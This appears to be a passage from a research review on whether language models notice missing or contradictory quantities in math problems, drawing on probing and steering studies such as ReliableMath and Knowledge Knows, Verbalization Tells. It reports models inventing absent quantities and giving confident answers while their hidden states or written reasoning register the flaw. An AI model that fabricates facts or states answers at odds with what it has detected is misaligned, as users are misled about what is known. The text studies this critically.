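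On GSM8K, the readable information consists of values. The experimenters translated each latent thought into the token it most favored and checked whether that token matched an intermediate result in the correct solution. Pause-as-thought produced more matches than CODI. Even a model trained on ordinary written solutions produced some matches when the experimenters inserted thought positions into its input. Finding intermediate values in CODI's thoughts is therefore not enough to show that its special training taught it to use those thoughts as a scratchpad.

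Removing the thoughts lowered GSM8K accuracy in most of the models, so the thoughts contribute something to arithmetic. But the loss doesn't show that the models use the readable values. In a replication with a Llama model of 1 billion parameters, removing the thoughts cut accuracy from 26.8% to 3.9% for Pause-as-thought, which never feeds a computed state back into itself. That was a larger drop than Coconut's, from 33.2% to 12.1%. Some of the loss may come from taking away positions where the model can do extra computation, or from giving it a format it did not see in training.

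The contrast between the tasks fits the idea that a model can identify a relevant path in one pass but needs extra steps to compute values. However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of arithmetic, because the researchers trained separate models for ProsQA and GSM8K, and the tasks differ in many other ways.

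## Whether models recognise that a needed quantity is missing

Nearly all the problems discussed so far have an answer, so a model can get them right without checking that it has every quantity it needs. Leaving out a necessary quantity tests whether the model does this. Suppose the pen problem gives the 14 red pens, the 6 blue ones and the 5 sold, but no price. Nobody can work out how much money the shop receives, but the program that multiplies the last two numbers still outputs 6 × 5 = 30. A model that identifies which quantities the money depends on would find that the price is missing. If the problem left out the 14 instead, the same model should still answer 15.

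### Invented quantities

When a problem lacks a needed quantity, models often make one up. In one problem, a television advertisement sells an appliance for three payments of $29.98, and the solver must find how much a customer saves by buying it through the advertisement. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, report that a model added a $9.99 handling charge that was not in the problem and answered 6.

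In *ReliableMath*, Xue, Zhu and colleagues (2025) built a collection of problems to measure such failures. They started with 313 solvable problems, ranging from high-school exercises to competition mathematics. GPT-4o extracted up to three necessary conditions from each problem, and DeepSeek-R1 rewrote the problem by either removing one of them or adding a condition that contradicts it. After checks by both models and by human experts, 1,102 unsolvable problems remained, 537 with a condition removed and 565 with a contradiction.

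With an ordinary prompt, DeepSeek-R1 pointed out the flaw in about 60% of its solutions but in none of its final answers. The prompt asked for an answer, so the model may have been following instructions. When the prompt allowed "unsolvable" as an answer, DeepSeek-R1 identified the problem as unsolvable in 55% of its final answers, compared with 34% for GPT-4o and 3% for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Models generally spotted contradictions more often than missing conditions, which Xue and colleagues attribute to models making up the missing condition.

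Even after being trained to do both, models can notice a gap without declining to answer. In *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) rewarded Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking for abstaining when a question lacked a premise. After training, the model noted the gap in 77.8% of such questions but abstained on only 63.6%.

The newest models may do much better. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) describes a related test that asks models to prove false statements. None of GPT-6 Astra's 168 responses claimed a proof; 77 identified the statement as false, and the other 91 said the model could not prove it. However, this test doesn't measure whether models notice a missing quantity, and the research on hidden states covers only smaller, open models.

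### A probe for the problem and a probe for the verdict

Xiros, Zoumpoulidi and Paraskevopoulos (2026), in *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells*, used the ReliableMath problems to study seven models with 4 to 31 billion parameters. They trained two linear probes on hidden states from 20 tokens in each written solution. The *knowledge* probe predicts whether the problem is solvable, and the *verbalization* probe predicts whether the solution treats it as solvable. The labels for the verbalization probe came from another language model, and on 100 solutions they matched human readers' labels almost perfectly.

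They score the probes by AUC (area under the curve), the kind of measure Mehrafarin and Konstas used for recovering and failed states. For the knowledge probe, AUC is the chance that a random example from an unsolvable problem gets a higher "unsolvable" score than a random example from a solvable one, so guessing gives 0.5. Accuracy would be misleading because 81% of the knowledge probe's training examples came from unsolvable problems.

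The last column gives the angle between the directions that the two probes use, calculated from the cosine similarities in the paper.

| Model | Knowledge AUC | Verbalization AUC | Angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.655 | 0.844 | 75° |
| DeepSeek R1 Llama 8B | 0.728 | 0.902 | 70° |
| Qwen3 4B Instruct | 0.790 | 0.831 | 62° |
| Qwen3 4B Thinking | 0.872 | 0.937 | 60° |
| Qwen3 30B Instruct | 0.824 | 0.850 | 50° |
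| Qwen3 30B Thinking | 0.851 | 0.929 | 52° |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.814 | 0.884 | 68° |

Xiros and colleagues conclude that models represent knowledge of whether a problem is solvable separately from what they say about it. The angle between their two probes shows that the directions overlap but are not the same, since unrelated directions would be nearly perpendicular. However, the angle alone doesn't show that the model holds a belief it fails to express. The labels the probes predict disagree whenever a model answers an unsolvable problem, so two probes that predict their labels well cannot be identical.

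Because the hidden states come from the written solution, the knowledge probe could also succeed by detecting whether the model rejected the problem as unsolvable. Suppose a model rejects 40% of the unsolvable problems and 5% of the solvable ones. A probe that detected only these rejections would have an AUC of (0.40 + 0.95)/2 = 0.675, which is higher than the knowledge probe's score for Llama 3.1 8B.

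This shortcut cannot explain all the scores. No model rejected more than 46% of its problems overall, so a probe that relied only on the shortcut could reach an AUC of at most about 0.78. The knowledge probes for five of the seven models did better, so they must have used information besides the final verdict. That could include doubts that a model wrote down before answering anyway.

The timing provides better evidence. In the DeepSeek model, the knowledge probe did better than chance from the start of the written reasoning and its score stayed fairly level, while the verbalization probe started lower and rose. So some information about solvability was available before the model reached a verdict. But we would also expect a level score if the probe were detecting a feature of the problem's text instead of a gap that the model discovers as it works.

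### Prompts that hint at a flaw

The researchers tried several prompts. One asked for a solution, a second allowed the answer "unsolvable", and a third added that the problem was very likely unsolvable. A fourth also said whether the flaw was a contradiction or missing information. Stronger hints increased rejections of unsolvable problems much more than rejections of solvable ones.

Switching from the ordinary prompt to the "very likely unsolvable" prompt changed the verbalization probe's prediction for 62% of the unsolvable problems in Gemma, and the knowledge probe's prediction for 15%. In Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 53% and 30%. Xiros and colleagues conclude that hints mainly change what a model says about solvability, not its internal understanding.

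This result follows largely from how the labels are defined. On unsolvable problems, the verbalization probe learns to separate solutions that reject the problem from solutions that answer it, and the hint changes whether the model rejects or answers. The knowledge label is the same for every prompt, and the researchers trained the knowledge probe on solutions from all the prompts together, so it learned to ignore the prompts' effects as far as it could. The same objection applies to their finding that invented answers differ from rejections mainly in verbalization.

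### Pushing models to reject a problem

To test whether these directions affect behavior, the researchers added them to the hidden states while models wrote. In Qwen3 4B Instruct, strong steering along the verbalization direction, or along a combination of the verbalization and knowledge directions, raised rejections of solvable problems from about 1% to 60–80%. Steering only at tokens where the knowledge probe gave a probability above 0.5 kept these rejections low and still increased rejections of unsolvable problems. The combined direction worked best in the 4-billion-parameter model, and the knowledge direction worked best in the 30-billion-parameter one.

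The improvement shows that the probe is accurate enough to help an outside system decide when to intervene, but not that the model relies on the same information without intervention. The effect of the knowledge direction is also hard to separate from that of the verbalization direction, because the two overlap. In Qwen3 30B Instruct, they are 50 degrees apart, so pushing the state along the knowledge direction also moves it about 0.65 times as far along the verbalization direction. Removing the shared part first would show whether the knowledge direction has an effect of its own.

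In Gemma and Llama 3.1 8B, steering changed the probes' scores but not how often the models rejected problems. The evidence therefore supports only the claim that these two models represent the information.

Sanyal, Pandey and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence is Not Competence*, report a similar null result, but they define "solvability" as whether the model itself solved the problem. On 423 solved and 423 unsolved problems matched for topic and length, probes on the last token of the prompt predicted success with about 74% accuracy. Steering raised the probe's estimated chance of success on hard math problems from 0.04 to 0.97, but the model's accuracy stayed at 8.4%.

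Sanyal and colleagues infer that the model's belief tracks its reasoning without influencing it. The jump in the probe's score is weak evidence that they changed a belief, because adding a probe's own direction to a hidden state always raises that probe's score. Even if they did change it, believing that a problem is easy would not give the model the steps needed to solve it. A fairer test of what such a belief does would measure whether the model attempts the problem, or how long it works before giving up.

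A model's internal state also seems to differ between problems it fails at and problems that have no answer. Wagner (2026), in *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, trained a probe to separate unanswerable general-knowledge questions from those a model had answered correctly. When tested on answerable questions that the model had got wrong, the probe grouped them with the correctly answered ones. The results of Sanyal and colleagues are therefore weak evidence about whether models recognise missing quantities.

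### Reasoning models that answer anyway

In the study with the invented handling charge, Liu and colleagues tested five reasoning models on SUM, a collection in which some problems lack key information and others have flaws such as unrealistic conditions. They prompted the models to reply "I don't know" if a problem was unsolvable, but the models did so for only 17% to 54% of the unanswerable problems. Otherwise, the models either invented details or went over the problem repeatedly until they reached the 10,000-token limit.

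The experimenters interrupted these failed attempts and asked for an immediate answer. In more than half of the attempts that went in circles, the model could answer "I don't know" at one of the stopping points. When asked why the question was unanswerable, the models often explained the flaw correctly. But asking this reveals that there is a flaw, so a correct explanation shows only that the model can find it when told to look. The model may not have found it earlier.

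Linear probes gave evidence of recognition without such a hint. Their accuracy at telling answerable from unanswerable problems rose as the models reasoned and mostly exceeded 80% by the end. Part of the rise may come from averaging the probe's output over all the tokens so far, which reduces noise as the text grows. Using the probe to decide when to encourage abstention raised the 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model's abstention rate from 17% to 61% and lowered its accuracy on answerable problems by only one percentage point.

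### Traces of the editing

A probe trained on whether problems are actually solvable can learn any difference between the solvable and unsolvable ones. In ReliableMath, DeepSeek-R1 rewrote every unsolvable problem, while the solvable ones are originals from well-known collections. The probe could therefore detect the style of the rewritten problems, if they have a recognizable one, or whether the model has seen a problem in training. Xiros and colleagues don't report a text-only baseline, which could detect a difference in style but not in familiarity. Including solvable problems that DeepSeek-R1 had reworded would control for both.

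A classifier can sometimes do well using only a question's wording. On one collection of general questions, Wagner found that such a classifier reached an AUC of 0.87, compared with 0.97 to 0.99 for probes on hidden states. On naturally occurring questions with false premises, the wording classifier reached only 0.59, but the probes also fell, to between 0.69 and 0.73.

Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026) provide good evidence in *Knowing When Not to Answer* that, for math problems, wording is not the whole explanation. They used the pairs in SUM, whose answerable and unanswerable versions differ as little as possible. A classifier based on word frequencies scored 0.24, worse than guessing, probably because a problem's near-identical partner with the opposite label was often in the training data. Probes on hidden states at the end of the prompt, before the model wrote any solution,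 separated the two groups well. Probes trained on SUM also worked on a second collection of math problems, and vice versa, with AUCs from 0.77 to 0.97 across six models. The models therefore probably encode something general about flawed math problems, although the experiment did not include ReliableMath.

A problem's true label, solvable or unsolvable, is also an imperfect proxy for what a model could know. In a follow-up, *More Capable, Less Faithful*, Zoumpoulidi, Xiros and Paraskevopoulos (2026) rename the knowledge probe's target "Solvability Belief" and call the true label a proxy for it. Llama 3.1 8B solved only 23% of the original problems in English. The experts who checked ReliableMath judged that 632 of the 1,102 flaws take step-by-step reasoning to find. A model that cannot follow the original solution may have no way to detect such a flaw, yet the problem's true label still counts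 as the model's knowledge.

### Contradictions in place of gaps

Slightly more than half of the unsolvable ReliableMath problems contain a contradiction rather than missing information. Xiros and colleagues don't report separate probe scores for the two types, and both examples they print in full are labeled as contradictions. One asks how many license plates have two different letters, then adds that the two letters must be the same. Llama 3.1 8B answered 1,170, although the knowledge probe classified the problem as unsolvable. A reader can find this flaw by comparing two phrases, without working out what the answer depends on.

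The overall AUC is an average over the two problem types, weighted by the number of problems in each. A score of 0.81 could therefore combine 0.90 for contradictions with 0.72 for removals. Models recognized contradictions more often in their written answers, which suggests a difference in that direction. Scoring the 537 removal problems separately would need no new experiments.

### Which quantity is missing

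Even a perfect score on problems with a quantity removed would not show that a model can identify the missing quantity. The pen problem is labelled "unsolvable" whether the price or the number of pens sold is missing, so a probe could get both versions right by detecting only that something is wrong.

Li, Kim and Wang (2025), in *QuestBench*, test for the particular quantity in models' answers. In their simplest example, Janet had some eggs and ate one, and the question is how many she has now. If $x_0$ is the starting number, $x_1$ the number eaten and $y$ the answer, then

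$$y = x_0 - x_1, \qquad x_1 = 1.$$

A problem is *underspecified* if its relations and given values do not determine the answer $y$. The model must choose what to ask for from a list, and the options here are the starting number, the number eaten or nothing. The right choice is an unknown quantity whose value would be enough to complete a route to $y$ in the dependency graph.

Leading models of 2024 chose correctly in over 80% of the school math problems but in fewer than half of the logic and planning problems. They sometimes failed even when they could solve the complete version. The high math scores are limited evidence that models know what an answer depends on, because a model can pick Janet's starting number just by noticing that the text omits it. If the problem also had an unknown quantity that doesn't affect the answer, such as the number of eggs her neighbor has, the model would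 have to work out which unknown matters.

A signal that tracks missing information should also disappear once the user supplies that information. Kamiński and colleagues tested this with 423 conversations in which a user reveals the conditions of a math, programming or writing task one message at a time. In 74% to 98% of the conversations, probes trained on single questions and applied without retraining indicated that the model had enough information one or two messages before it did. Probes trained on the conversations themselves did much better, but no better than a classifier that used only the words in the user's messages. The unfamiliar format may explain part of the first probes' failure, but a signal tied to a particular missing quantity should have persisted until the user supplied it.
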